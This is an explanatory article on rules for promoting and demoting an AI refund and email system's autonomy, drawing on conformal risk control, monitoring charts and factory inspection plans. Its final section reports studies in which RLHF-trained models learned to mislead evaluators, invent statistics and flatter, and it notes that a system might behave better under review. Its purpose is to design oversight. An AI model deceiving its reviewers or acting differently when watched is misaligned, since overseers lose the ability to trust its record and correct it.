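Ou's explanation is that once the gateway is confident about a kind of action, it never asks about it again. An early mistake therefore stays uncorrected, and the gateway can't detect when the reviewer's view changes. If the shop's gateway had learned to pay every refund for a late parcel, it would keep doing so after the shop tightened its policy. With fast enough forgetting, the prediction would eventually drift back towards 50% and the gateway would ask again, but it would also repeat many questions whose answers hadn't changed.

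A more direct remedy is to ask occasionally even when the software is confident. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) does this with a small probability when a weak automatic check has confidently accepted or rejected an answer. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026) simulated random exploration for a system that predicts which of an agent's calls to its skills are worth making. Predictions improved on average as exploration increased, but the results varied a good deal and didn't include the cost of the extra calls. The shop would also need to record how likely it was to check each case. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a content-checking system in production, warns that evaluations can otherwise become biased. If the shop checks 5% of confident cases, each one it checks has to count as 20 in the evaluation.

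Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use such spot checks to provide a guarantee about the share of all mistakes that nobody reviews. Their simplest method sends a person every output whose confidence score is below a threshold, and each other output with a small probability. The method aims to keep the share of unreviewed mistakes close to a chosen limit.

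Suppose the shop accepts that 10% of wrong refunds may escape review, spot-checks 5% of the confident cases and sets the method's step size to 0.01. If a spot check finds a wrong refund, the threshold rises by 0.17, because at a 5% checking rate that mistake represents about 20 like it. Each wrong refund found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001, and correct refunds leave it unchanged. The result holds for any sequence of cases, even if the system changes or its confidence scores are poor.

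But the guarantee can take a long time to become useful. With these settings, it takes 6,000 wrong drafts before the share of mistakes that escape review, averaged over the random checks, is certain to be within two percentage points of the limit. At 1,000 drafts a day, that takes 60 days if 10% of drafts are wrong and 600 days if 1% are. For rare mistakes, Gibbs and colleagues offer another version that limits unreviewed mistakes as a share of all outputs.

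They also assume that reviewers are always right. If the shop's reviewers caught only 80% of the mistakes they reviewed, about 28% of wrong refunds would get through instead of 10%.

### Putting a limit on errors

Ou's thresholds come from tuning and carry no guarantee about errors. Selective prediction focuses on errors instead. A system answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains, which in the shop means sending the draft to a reviewer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the system answers and selective risk as the average loss on those cases. If the shop's system pays 700 of 1,000 refunds by itself and seven of those 700 are wrong, its coverage is 70% and its selective risk is 1%. A stricter threshold can lower the risk but gives people more to review.

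Conformal risk control is a way to choose the threshold so that the expected loss on the next case stays at or below a chosen limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves this guarantee for bounded losses that change in only one direction as the threshold moves. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) apply the method to an agent that operates a phone. One model gives each proposed tap or swipe a risk score, and the agent executes those that score at or below a threshold. A second model decides whether to abort a riskier action, ask the user to confirm it or have the agent reconsider.

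To set the threshold, they need a set of n actions with labels showing which were harmful. They choose the highest threshold that satisfies

(harmful actions that would be executed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next action is harmful. If the shop had 999 past drafts with known right answers and a limit of 1%, it could raise the threshold until the system would pay nine of the wrong ones. The expected share of future drafts that are both wrong and paid without review would then be at most 1%.

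This is a share of all drafts, so if the system paid only 500 of the 999 itself, nine wrong ones would be 1.8% of its own payments. The formula from Feng, Du and colleagues therefore doesn't guarantee that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, although they describe a 1% limit that way. In one test with a 5% limit, the agent executed 90% of 1,075 proposed actions. The harmful actions it executed made up 2.4% of all proposals, or 2.7% of executed actions. Both figures were within the limit, but the gap between them would be wider for a system that abstained more often.

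The shop probably cares more about the share of its unsupervised payments that are wrong. The original theorem doesn't cover that share, because the share can rise or fall as the threshold changes. If the system went from paying 500 refunds with five mistakes to paying 600 with the same five, its error rate would fall from 1% to about 0.8%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes the two goals and describes other methods that control the error rate among accepted answers.

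Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses confidence bounds for this purpose. The risk that a certified threshold misses its target is at most 10% if the labelled cases are independent and come from the same source as later ones. Kotte also derives that a system with an overall error rate of μ and a target of α must abstain on at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of cases. With 10% of drafts wrong and a target of 1.25%, the shop would have to review at least 8.9% of drafts, even if its confidence scores ranked every draft perfectly.

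Real scores are much worse than that. Kotte tested six language models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. The models' average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, and their error rates on different datasets from 3% to 80%. At strict targets, the most successful of three methods could certify a threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, data, score and target. None of those 80 exceeded its target on the test data.

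### When conditions change

Conformal risk control requires the labelled cases and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A new returns policy or a new language model would break this assumption. If the only change is that the shop sells more of one product, it may be able to give the labelled cases about that product more weight, much as Feng, Du and colleagues propose for changes in the mix of phone apps. Reweighting can't help if the old labels are now wrong.

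Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 trials. Adjusting the threshold after each observed error didn't reduce that number, because at least 40% of the models' answers on the new data were wrong. When the change was gradual, adjustment cut failures from 15 of 25 to one.

Kotte proves that if a system gets feedback only on the outputs it releases, no method that releases anything can guarantee the target under arbitrary change. The system also needs feedback on whether the outputs it held back were right. A monitor with that feedback met the target in all 16 trials because it abstained whenever it couldn't certify the risk. The shop would have this feedback for refunds that went to a reviewer, but not for those it blocked automatically.

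### Approvals or correct answers

The main objection to Ou's approach is that it predicts approval, and reviewers approve things that are wrong. If the shop's reviewers get tired and approve nearly everything, the gateway will learn to pay nearly everything. The decay makes this worse by giving recent approvals more weight, so a few careless weeks can outweigh months of careful review.

Reviewers also disagree. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports only moderate agreement on 125 hand-labelled agent actions, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the shop combined decisions from a strict reviewer and a lenient one, many predictions would stay near 50%, and the gateway would keep asking about those refunds even though more answers couldn't settle the disagreement. The gateway would do better to learn a separate line for each reviewer, or the shop could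 agree on a policy first.

Approval is the right thing to predict when the answer depends mostly on what a person wants, such as whether an agent may rearrange their files. But a refund usually has a right answer, so the shop could instead train the same model on whether each refund turned out to be correct. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) takes a similar approach to fraud, using outcomes from randomised audits and leaving cases with analysts when the evidence doesn't support automation.

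*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses an automatic verifier instead of approvals. Its main example is a question-answering system that a hospital updates every week. The verifier checks the system's answers against rules about doses, drug interactions and guidelines, and the hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail. Each update changes how the system's confidence relates to its mistakes, so a threshold set beforehand may no longer be valid.

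The method keeps a running score for each of 15 possible thresholds, much as Wald's test does for a single error rate, and uses the most permissive threshold that has passed. With high probability, the failure rate among released answers stays within the limit plus a margin at all times, and the margin shrinks as the system releases more answers. This bound requires well-ordered confidence scores and limits on how quickly conditions change. In tests on recorded and live streams of questions, it was the only one of ten methods that stayed within its limit and kept releasing answers in every setting.

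The guarantee covers only what the verifier can check. The shop's software can verify that an order exists and that nobody has already refunded it. If those checks can run before payment, the shop should use them to stop bad refunds. The software can't check whether the coffee grinder arrived with a cracked lid, so for that part of the decision the shop still depends on a person's judgment or later evidence.

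## When should autonomy be withdrawn, and how is it regained?

A system that deserved its promotion can still get worse, so the shop has to decide in advance when to take autonomy back. It needs four triggers because each detects a different problem.

| Trigger | Problem it detects | Example in the shop | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe incident | A failure too harmful to risk twice | The system pays $20,000 to a stolen account | Stop that kind of action and look for the cause |
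| Error rate above a limit | A lasting rise in ordinary mistakes | Graders find three times as many wrong emails as usual | Review every email again |
| Change to the system or its inputs | A record that may no longer apply | The supplier replaces the language model | Test the new version before it acts alone |
| Long disuse | Changes that nobody noticed | Gift returns start again after eleven months | Review the first drafts |

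An error rate is a poor guide to severe incidents. If one of the last 100 refunds went to a stolen account and the rest were right, the system still has a 99% record. The shop therefore needs a written list of severe incidents, any one of which is enough for a demotion. It should choose these incidents carefully. Sato, for example, counts an urgent request for a human decision as a strongly negative event if nobody answers in time, so an agent could be demoted because a reviewer was away.

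### Setting a limit on the error rate

The shop's system also writes emails to customers. Suppose a wrong email costs $30 to fix, and a review costs $2 and catches 80% of mistakes. The shop should then let the system send emails without review as long as it gets fewer than 8.3% of them wrong. It currently gets 5% wrong. After promotion, people grade some of the emails, and the shop demotes the system if six or more in a window of 50 graded emails need correction.

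By bad luck alone, the system will fail in 3.8% of windows. Over 20 windows, the chance of at least one undeserved demotion is 54%. If the error rate rises to 15%, the rule catches it in 78% of windows. Other limits give a different balance:

| Wrong emails needed for demotion | Undeserved demotion, one window | Undeserved demotion, 20 windows | Rise to 15% caught, one window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 46% | almost 100% | 99% |
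| 4 or more | 24% | over 99% | 95% |
| 5 or more | 10% | 89% | 89% |
| 6 or more | 3.8% | 54% | 78% |
| 7 or more | 1.2% | 21% | 64% |

With only 50 grades, the shop can't avoid both kinds of error. A window of 100 grades with a limit of ten does better, with a 2.8% risk of undeserved demotion and a 94% chance of catching the rise, but takes twice as long to fill.

The wait can be long even with a window of 50 grades. If people grade only 10% of emails, 50 grades take 500 emails, or five days at 100 emails a day. Because the rule misses the rise in errors in some windows, the average delay is about 640 emails, 96 of them wrong. These figures also assume that graders notice every mistake. If they notice 80%, the rule catches the rise in only 56% of windows.

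The shop can't use the same limit for refunds, where the highest acceptable error rate is 1.25%. Under that limit, a refund system that was wrong 5% of the time would keep its autonomy in 96% of windows. Demoting the system at two wrong refunds out of 50 would work better. That rule would demote a good system that was wrong 0.25% of the time in 0.7% of windows, and one that was wrong 5% of the time in 72%.

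### A running score

A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, doesn't wait for a window to fill. For the emails, the shop could start a score at zero and update it after every grade:

- Add 9 for a wrong email.
- Subtract 1 for a correct email, but never go below zero.
- Demote the system when the score reaches 30.

If one email in ten is wrong, the additions and subtractions cancel out. Below that error rate the score tends to fall, and above it the score tends to rise. If the first graded email is wrong, the next five are right, and the seventh is wrong, the score goes up to 9, down to 4 and up to 13. Two more wrong emails take it to 31, and the shop demotes the system after nine grades.

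The window rule and the chart give false alarms about equally often, but the chart detects real problems sooner. The figures below are the average number of graded emails before a demotion, assuming the error rate changes when the window has just begun and the score is zero.

| Error rate | Window of 50, limit of 6 | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (undeserved demotion) | 1,320 | 1,280 |
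| 10% | 130 | 123 |
| 15% | 64 | 47 |
| 50% | 50 | 8 |

The chart can also accumulate evidence of a small, lasting rise in the error rate, which is lost when each window is judged separately. Four windows with five wrong emails each would all stay under the limit of six, although the system had probably got worse. This particular chart would hardly move either, because its score stays level on average when 10% of emails are wrong. To look for a rise from 5% to 10%, the shop should add about 13 for each wrong email. The score would then go up by 20 in each of those windows and eventually reach the shop's alarm level.

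### Two thresholds

Suppose the shop promoted the email system when at most 5% of graded emails were wrong and demoted it as soon as the share went above 5%. In a window of 50 emails, three wrong ones would trigger a demotion. A system with a constant 5% error rate would lose its autonomy in 46% of windows, then often qualify again in the next one. Reviewers would keep starting and stopping work even though the system hadn't changed.

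The shop avoids this by promoting at 95% correct and demoting only at 88% or below, which means at least six wrong out of 50. AWS uses the engineering term "hysteresis" for such a gap. The drawback is that a system's accuracy can stay within the gap. A system that was wrong 10% of the time would usually fail to earn promotion, but would keep any autonomy it already had in 62% of windows.

Promotion and demotion also differ in who decides. A manager can decide promotions, since they can nearly always wait, but software should be able to demote a system immediately. Suppose the refund system starts getting 5% of refunds wrong on a Saturday morning, and the manager is away until Monday. If the shop waits for her, the system will pay about 100 wrong refunds over the weekend, at a cost of $20,000. If software demotes the system by mistake, the 2,000 unnecessary reviews will cost $4,000.

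ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), an international standard for checking batches of goods, makes a similar distinction. Inspection becomes stricter automatically when quality falls, but the responsible authority decides whether to make it lighter. In *Earned, Not Configured*, shyanming argues that anyone should be able to lower an agent's autonomy quickly in an emergency, with only a log entry afterwards.

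### The cost of demoting too quickly

Some designs speed up demotion by giving failures extra weight. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, multiply the counts of past successes and failures by a forgetting factor after each check, then add 1 for a success or a larger number, w, for a failure. If an agent passes a share r of its checks, its trust score settles at:

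r / (r + w(1 − r))

With w = 3, an agent that passes 90% of checks scores 75%, and one that passes 30% scores about 13%. An organisation that set a threshold of 95% on this score would therefore require a pass rate of at least 98.3%. In a simulation, an agent that stayed agreeable while its reliability collapsed lost its permissions within a few interactions.

A score that falls this quickly also reacts strongly to bad luck. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, an agent that passes 98% of checks has a score of about 94%. One failure lowers the score to 82%, and the agent then needs 13 successes in a row to get back to 90%.

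Every undeserved demotion sends work back to people who may no longer have time for it. Suppose the shop kept three reviewers after promoting the refund system, and each can check 160 refunds a day. If all 1,000 daily refunds need review again, the queue grows by 520 a day. Customers wait for their money, and the reviewers start to hurry. If the system is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to 30%, they miss 14 wrong refunds a day instead of four. Their approval rate rises to at least 99.4%, which makes the system look ready for promotion again.

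The shop can limit the extra work by demoting the system only for the kind of refund that has gone wrong. It could also grade more outputs before bringing back full review, or delay payments to leave time to cancel the bad ones.

### Dodge's plan for factories

Factories had to decide when to relax and restore inspection long before AI. In 1943 the American statistician Harold Dodge published a plan for checking items as they came off a production line. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its two steps:

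1. Inspect every item until i good ones have come in a row.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items, chosen so that the sample is unbiased. After the first defective item, return to step 1.

If a share p of items is defective, then in the long run:

share inspected = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

Suppose the shop used i = 50 and f = 10% for a refund system that was wrong 2% of the time, and reviewers caught every wrong refund they checked. They would have to check 87 refunds on average to see 50 correct ones in a row. They would then check one refund in ten, and the system would handle 500 on average before they found a mistake. Ten of those 500 would be wrong, and nine of the ten would be paid without being checked. Over the full 587 refunds, reviewers would check about 23%, and about 1.5% would be wrong and paid. Simulations by Mayureesawan suggest that these long-run formulas are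 accurate for production runs of at least 2,000 items. The shop would handle that many refunds in two days.

Under this plan, reviewers check more of a worse system's refunds, and nobody has to estimate its error rate. If 10% of refunds were wrong, the system would seldom get 50 right in a row, so reviewers would check 96% of them, and only 0.4% of all refunds would be wrong and paid. With a constant error rate, the shop would pay the most wrong refunds if that rate were about 4%. Roughly 2.2% of all refunds would then be wrong and paid.

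That ceiling holds only if reviewers catch every mistake in the payments they check. If they caught only 80%, wrong payments would rise from 1.5% to 1.7% with the first system and from 0.4% to 3% with the worse one. The rate would keep growing as the system got worse, because reviewers would miss one mistake in five even if they checked every payment.

Dodge also assumed statistical control, which *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, defines as every item having the same chance of being defective, independently of the others. In *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, Lieberman (1953) proved that defective output still has a limit without that assumption, though a different one. For the shop, it is 15%. To reach it, the system would have to be perfect during full review and wrong every time afterwards. It would get 50 refunds right, then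 send out an average of nine wrong ones before a spot check caught the next. Hryniewicz notes that critics find this hardly realistic, because it would take an all-knowing demon trying to outwit the inspector. An AI system that behaved better under review would come closer to this worst case than a factory machine does.

Hryniewicz considers the return to full inspection after a single defect to be the plan's weakest point, because the workload changes so often. Statisticians have since proposed several less abrupt rules, which the shop could adapt:

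- Dodge and Torrey (1951) return to full inspection only if a second defect turns up soon after the first, usually within the next i inspected items.
- They also proposed checking the four items immediately after the first defect. If 2% of refunds were wrong, there would be an 8% chance of finding another mistake among those four. If half were wrong, the chance would be 94%.
- Derman and colleagues respond to a defect by also dealing with the other items in the segment it came from. The shop could check the nine refunds that its spot check had skipped, which would be especially useful if it could still cancel them.
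- Balamurali and colleagues (2005) raise the sampling rate after a certain number of defects and return to full inspection only after more.

### Switching rules for batches

ISO's standard, numbered 2859-1, applies to batches instead of single items. Inspectors take a sample from each batch and accept or reject the whole batch on the result. They begin with normal inspection, then move to a tightened or reduced version depending on how earlier batches did. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives these conditions:

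| Current inspection | Condition | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two rejections within five or fewer consecutive batches | Tightened |
| Tightened | Five batches accepted in a row | Normal |
| Tightened | Five batches rejected | Stop inspecting |
| Normal | A running score of at least 30 | Reduced |
| Reduced | One batch rejected | Normal |

A producer on reduced inspection loses that status after one rejection, while a producer on normal inspection gets some allowance for bad luck. If 5% of a good producer's batches fail by chance, the probability of two or more failures in any five batches is only 2.3%.

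The option to stop altogether is worth copying. If a demoted system keeps failing, correcting its drafts may cost the shop more than having employees write them. The shop should then stop using the system until somebody fixes it.

### New models, prompts and tools

When part of a system changes, the shop could discard the old record, keep some of it, or test the new version on old cases.

A full reset is the safest choice, and it is quick when tasks are frequent. The refund system would need 239 clean drafts to show again that its error rate was below 1.25%. Reviewing them would cost $478 and take a few hours at 1,000 refunds a day. A system that handled only ten tasks a day would need 24 days, so if the supplier updated the model every month and each update triggered a reset, that system would rarely act alone.

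With partial credit, the shop might count 100 of the old clean drafts and ask for another 139. This may be reasonable after a small change to the prompt, but the shop can't tell from the old record how similar the two versions are. Schachter raises his measure of uncertainty when the underlying model changes, so the agent may have to ask for approval again even though its successes and failures stay on record. He doesn't explain how large the increase should be.

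A regression test gives evidence about the new version itself. Suppose the ledger contains 500 old refunds with answers that people have carefully checked. The shop runs the new version on all of them without issuing any refunds. If it makes the same decision as the old version in 488 cases, the shop already knows whether those decisions are right, and an employee has to look at only the other 12. The test is less informative if the shop keeps adjusting the prompt until the new version passes, or if current complaints are unlike the old ones. The shop should reserve some cases for a final test and grade more outputs than usual for the first week.

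AWS runs such a test after every change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools. The test includes hostile cases, such as attempts to make the agent leak data, and a single unauthorised tool call in any of them blocks the release. When AWS's software demotes an agent for poor safety, it also restores the last version that passed. This helps because the old version's record still applies, provided the surrounding work hasn't changed.

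A new tool needs separate treatment. If the system can now issue store credit as well as refunds, a regression test on refunds may show that it still handles refunds correctly. But that test can't justify letting the system issue store credit unsupervised, because it has no record of doing so.

Factories also take account of changes like these. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005) includes rules for skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors let some batches through without checking them. A product qualifies only if its design is stable and its supplier has had no change that might harm quality.

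### Decay after disuse

A system's surroundings can change while it is idle, even though the software itself doesn't degrade from disuse. By the time gift returns start again in December, the shop may have a new returns policy, a new payment provider and different products. Time since last use is a rough proxy for these changes.

Schachter starts to reduce a record after a week without an update. Each day, he multiplies both the success and failure counts by 0.95, though neither can fall below 1. After 60 days, only about 5% of a large count remains. Because both counts shrink by the same proportion, the trust score stays much the same at first, but its uncertainty grows.

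An agent with 96 successes and 6 failures loses the right to act alone about seven weeks after its last update, and after two months it can only write drafts for approval. An agent with 1,001 successes and 1 failure can act alone for about three months without an update. A long record therefore protects an agent for longer, even though the shop's policy is just as likely to have changed.

Schachter credits this decay with catching a real decline. After a supplier updated its model, one agent's emails got worse, and the agent went from acting alone to drafting within two weeks. The daily factor can't have caused this drop by itself, because it would take more than two weeks to lower even an agent with barely enough evidence to act alone that far. Rejections, heavy edits or the separate adjustment for model changes probably caused much of the drop.

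In Sato's design, an idle agent's scores move towards the neutral value of 0.5. Each score's distance from 0.5 has to shrink by at least half every 30 days for effectiveness and precision, every 45 days for judgment and adaptability, and every 60 days for self-assessment. If the distance halved exactly, an effectiveness score of 0.9 would fall to 0.7 after 30 days and 0.6 after 60. The self-assessment score changes most slowly because Sato regards self-assessment as a stable part of an agent's design, whereas effectiveness depends on current conditions.

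Two of Sato's rules conflict for agents with poor records. One forbids scores from rising without new evidence, while the other raises scores below 0.5 towards 0.5 over time. Under the second rule, an agent with a score of 0.1 could reach 0.3 by doing nothing for one half-life. The first rule is safer, because an agent shouldn't be able to raise its score by waiting.

In Sato's design, decay can lead to a recommendation for a person to consider, but it doesn't directly reduce an agent's authority. Anyone issuing new permissions must see a warning if a score has decayed by more than 0.2 from its peak. ISO's rules for skip-lot inspection are stricter about gaps. Unless the parties agree otherwise, they require a product to have been in production for six months, with at least one batch a month.

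### Earning autonomy again

The steps a system must take after a demotion should depend on why it was demoted. Many demotions will be undeserved if real declines are rare. Suppose the email system's error rate is 15% in one window out of 50 and 5% in the rest. Even with the limit of six, about 70% of demotions would then be due to chance.

Full review provides new evidence quickly. At 100 emails a day, people can grade 100 drafts in one day, compared with ten days when they grade only a tenth of the emails. The shop could give the email system its autonomy back if no more than nine of the next 100 drafts were wrong. A system with an error rate of 5% would pass 97% of the time, and one with an error rate of 15% would pass 6% of the time. ISO's skip-lot rules have a similar intermediate status, called interruption, after which a product either returns to skip-lot inspection or goes back to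 checks on every batch.

If the shop finds a cause and fixes it, the repaired system is a new version. It should pass a regression test that includes the cases that went wrong, and only drafts made after the repair should count towards promotion. Otherwise, old approvals still in the window can get the system promoted again almost at once. After the refund to the stolen account, for example, the system still had 99 correct refunds out of 100.

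Deciding when to restore autonomy is harder after a severe incident with no known cause. A run of correct ordinary refunds is weak evidence of whether the system would pay a thief again, so the shop should keep reviewing the affected kind of action until it understands what happened. Sato's 30-day wait after a strongly negative event gives people time to investigate, but the problem may remain afterward.

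Each demotion calls for more evidence before the next promotion. If a bad refund system has a 5% chance of passing each trial, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one trial out of ten. The shop could halve the chance of a bad system passing after each demotion by requiring 239 clean drafts in the first trial, 294 in the second and 349 in the third. The total risk of promoting a system at the 1.25% limit would then stay below 10%, however many times it tried.

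The Russian statistician Belyaev proposed a similar rule for factories in 1975. Inspectors might begin with a target of 50 good items, and every defect adds 50 to the number still to go. If the thirtieth item is defective, they need 70 more instead of 20. Hryniewicz points out that a sufficiently poor process eventually stays under full inspection permanently. With a target of 50, this happens at a defect rate of 2% or more, because defects then add items to the target at least as fast as inspectors can check them.

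## How can an approval record be gamed?

The rules for promotion and demotion depend on the approval record being a fair sample of the system's work. It may not be, because nearly everyone involved gains something from a promotion. The vendor keeps its customer, and the team gets its reviewers back for other work. Training also pushes some systems towards whatever people approve. Tired reviewers raise the approval rate by accident, but gaming is driven by these incentives and by training, so it tends to grow as an organisation relies more on the rate.

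### Systems trained on approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training favours answers that the second model scores highly. A wrong answer that convinces the raters gets the same reward as a right one.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval teaches a model to convince people without being right. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computing students had ten minutes to judge each program. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

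| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval rate | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 70% | 52% |

After the training, the share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after the training and tried more tests on them, so they hadn't become lazier. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and some wrong answers included invented statistics. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models got more answers right and misled people far less often when wrong.

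In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems in the experiment's code. The code had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model wasn't given the passages, so it could only reward arguments for sounding good. With the full passages and a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

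The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect on programs. In a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team stand by their claim and say they withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, because real people don't have time to check long documents.

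That reply is relevant to the shop, whose reviewers may see a draft and its explanation but not the order history. Without that history, they too can only judge whether the explanation sounds good. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reviewers who lack information than about RLHF in general.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap using two versions of a shopping chatbot. One learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. A language model supplied both sets of ratings. Then 200 people used the chatbots to shop for products with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution.

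| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Benefit to the buyer | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The first chatbot left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing, which counted as a benefit of zero. Their immediate ratings did not show this. An approval is also an immediate rating, which is another reason for the shop to check a month later how refunds turned out.

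*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction while increasing paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, by 57.8% in a marketplace test and by less than 10% on two other tests. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. But combining guidance on strategy, a stronger starting model and a reward that also depended on how the model persuaded people improved both its conduct and its persuasiveness.

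This has affected a product in use. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Chandna and his colleagues also accept that training on users' feedback has given deployed systems an incentive to mislead.

The shop could create the same pressure without training anything. Suppose it tries two prompts and keeps the one with the higher approval rate. With the first, 5% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those. With the second, 10% are wrong, but its explanations are so polished that reviewers catch only 30%. If reviewers never correct a good draft, the approval rates are 96% and 97%, so the shop keeps the second prompt. Out of every 1,000 drafts, reviewers let through 70 wrong refunds instead of 10.

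### Choosing and splitting cases

An operator, the person or company running the system, can improve the record by choosing which cases go into it. Suppose half of the shop's refunds are for double charges, where the system is wrong 0.2% of the time, and half are for damaged goods, where it is wrong 10% of the time. If the system gets a random mix of the two, its chance of producing 239 correct drafts in a row is less than one in 250,000. If the operator sends it only double charges until it is promoted, the chance is 62%.

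A system can also raise its approval rate by passing difficult cases to people, if the record leaves those cases out. Asking for help is often right, so the operator shouldn't penalize it. The operator should instead record how many cases the system passed on, and grant more autonomy only for the kinds of case the system handled itself.

Splitting a large action into smaller ones inflates the approval record as well as avoiding approval thresholds. If an operator splits one $5,000 refund into 100 payments of $50 and reviewers approve them all, the record gains 100 approvals for a single decision. The shop can prevent this by counting each customer's claim once, however many payments it involves.

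### Small refunds before a large one

Online marketplaces have long had sellers who earn a good rating on cheap items and then cheat on an expensive one. A draft Wikipedia article on reputation systems calls this the "value imbalance problem". In the shop, a dishonest operator could let the system pay 500 correct refunds of $5 each and then have it send $5,000 to an accomplice.

Correct drafts on 500 small refunds are weak evidence that the system will handle a $5,000 refund correctly. Even if size made no difference to how often the system goes wrong, 500 correct drafts can't rule out an error rate of 0.6%. At that rate, mistakes would cost an average of about 3 cents per $5 refund but $30 per $5,000 refund, while skipping review would save $2 per refund. If reviewers catch 80% of mistakes, skipping review of $5,000 refunds saves money only when the error rate is below 0.05%, and it takes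 about 5,990 correct drafts to establish that. These calculations don't apply to someone who behaves well on small refunds in order to get a chance at a large one.

Weighting the record by value makes the theft much easier to see afterward but doesn't help predict it. After the theft, 500 of 501 refunds are correct, a rate of 99.8%. By value, only $2,500 of $7,500 went to the right people, a rate of 33%. Both rates were 100% just before the theft.

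Weighting also makes the record less informative, because a few large refunds dominate it. To estimate how many equally weighted cases a weighted sample is equivalent to, statisticians square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of the squared weights. By that formula, a record of 500 refunds of $5 and five refunds of $500 is equivalent to about 20 cases.

A per-task limit restricts losses in advance. If a record of refunds up to $10 earns the system permission only for refunds up to $10, an operator who cheats can steal no more than $10 at a time. A daily limit on total refunds stops the operator from repeating the theft hundreds of times. Larger refunds must either earn permission through their own record or stay under a fixed ceiling that no record can raise.

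### Alternating good and bad conduct

A long good record can also hide a series of small abuses. If the shop calculates the approval rate over the system's whole history, then after 1,000 correct refunds the system can issue 52 bad ones without the rate falling below 95%. At $200 each, the bad refunds would total $10,400. The Wikipedia draft warns that simple sums and averages may fail to reveal such abuses.

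Counting only the last 100 refunds limits how much credit past good conduct can earn, but someone who knew the rule could still slip in five bad refunds out of every 100 indefinitely. The shop can make this harder by choosing at random which refunds to grade, so that nobody knows which ones will count. It can also keep a list of serious incidents that good conduct never erases.

An approval record can also be exploited when errors are reported late, a problem the draft calls "reputation lag". Suppose customers and banks take a month to report refunds that went to the wrong person. A thief who finds a weakness in the promoted system can use it for that month while the ledger still shows no errors. If 1% of the shop's 1,000 daily refunds went to the thief, the shop would lose $60,000 before the first report arrived. A daily spending limit would reduce that loss, but a stricter promotion threshold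 would not.

### Teams in a hurry

A team under pressure to save money may approve drafts quickly because it wants the system promoted. Suppose the refund system is wrong 5% of the time. If reviewers catch 80% of its mistakes, it has about one chance in 17,000 of getting 239 approvals in a row. If they rush and catch only 10%, the chance is 30%. This hypothetical example shows how much a promotion rule depends on people who may want a particular result.

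The team could also make the record look good while still giving customers the right refunds. A reviewer who spots a wrong amount could approve the draft anyway, then correct the payment by hand in another program. The ledger would show an approval without changes, and the shop would notice the error only if it compared the approved draft with the amount actually refunded.

A manager could look for these problems before signing a promotion. Warning signs include a jump in review speed near the threshold and an unusual number of later adjustments to approved refunds. The manager's own budget also shouldn't depend on the promotion.

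### New names for old products

A vendor might be able to escape a product's bad record simply by renaming it. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) explains that reputation models assume identities last, but an agent with a low reputation may change its identity and start again.

In the shop, a system is supposed to need extra evidence after each demotion, and renaming it would cancel that requirement. A bad system that came back under a new name each time would face only the first and easiest trial, and would probably pass it after enough attempts.

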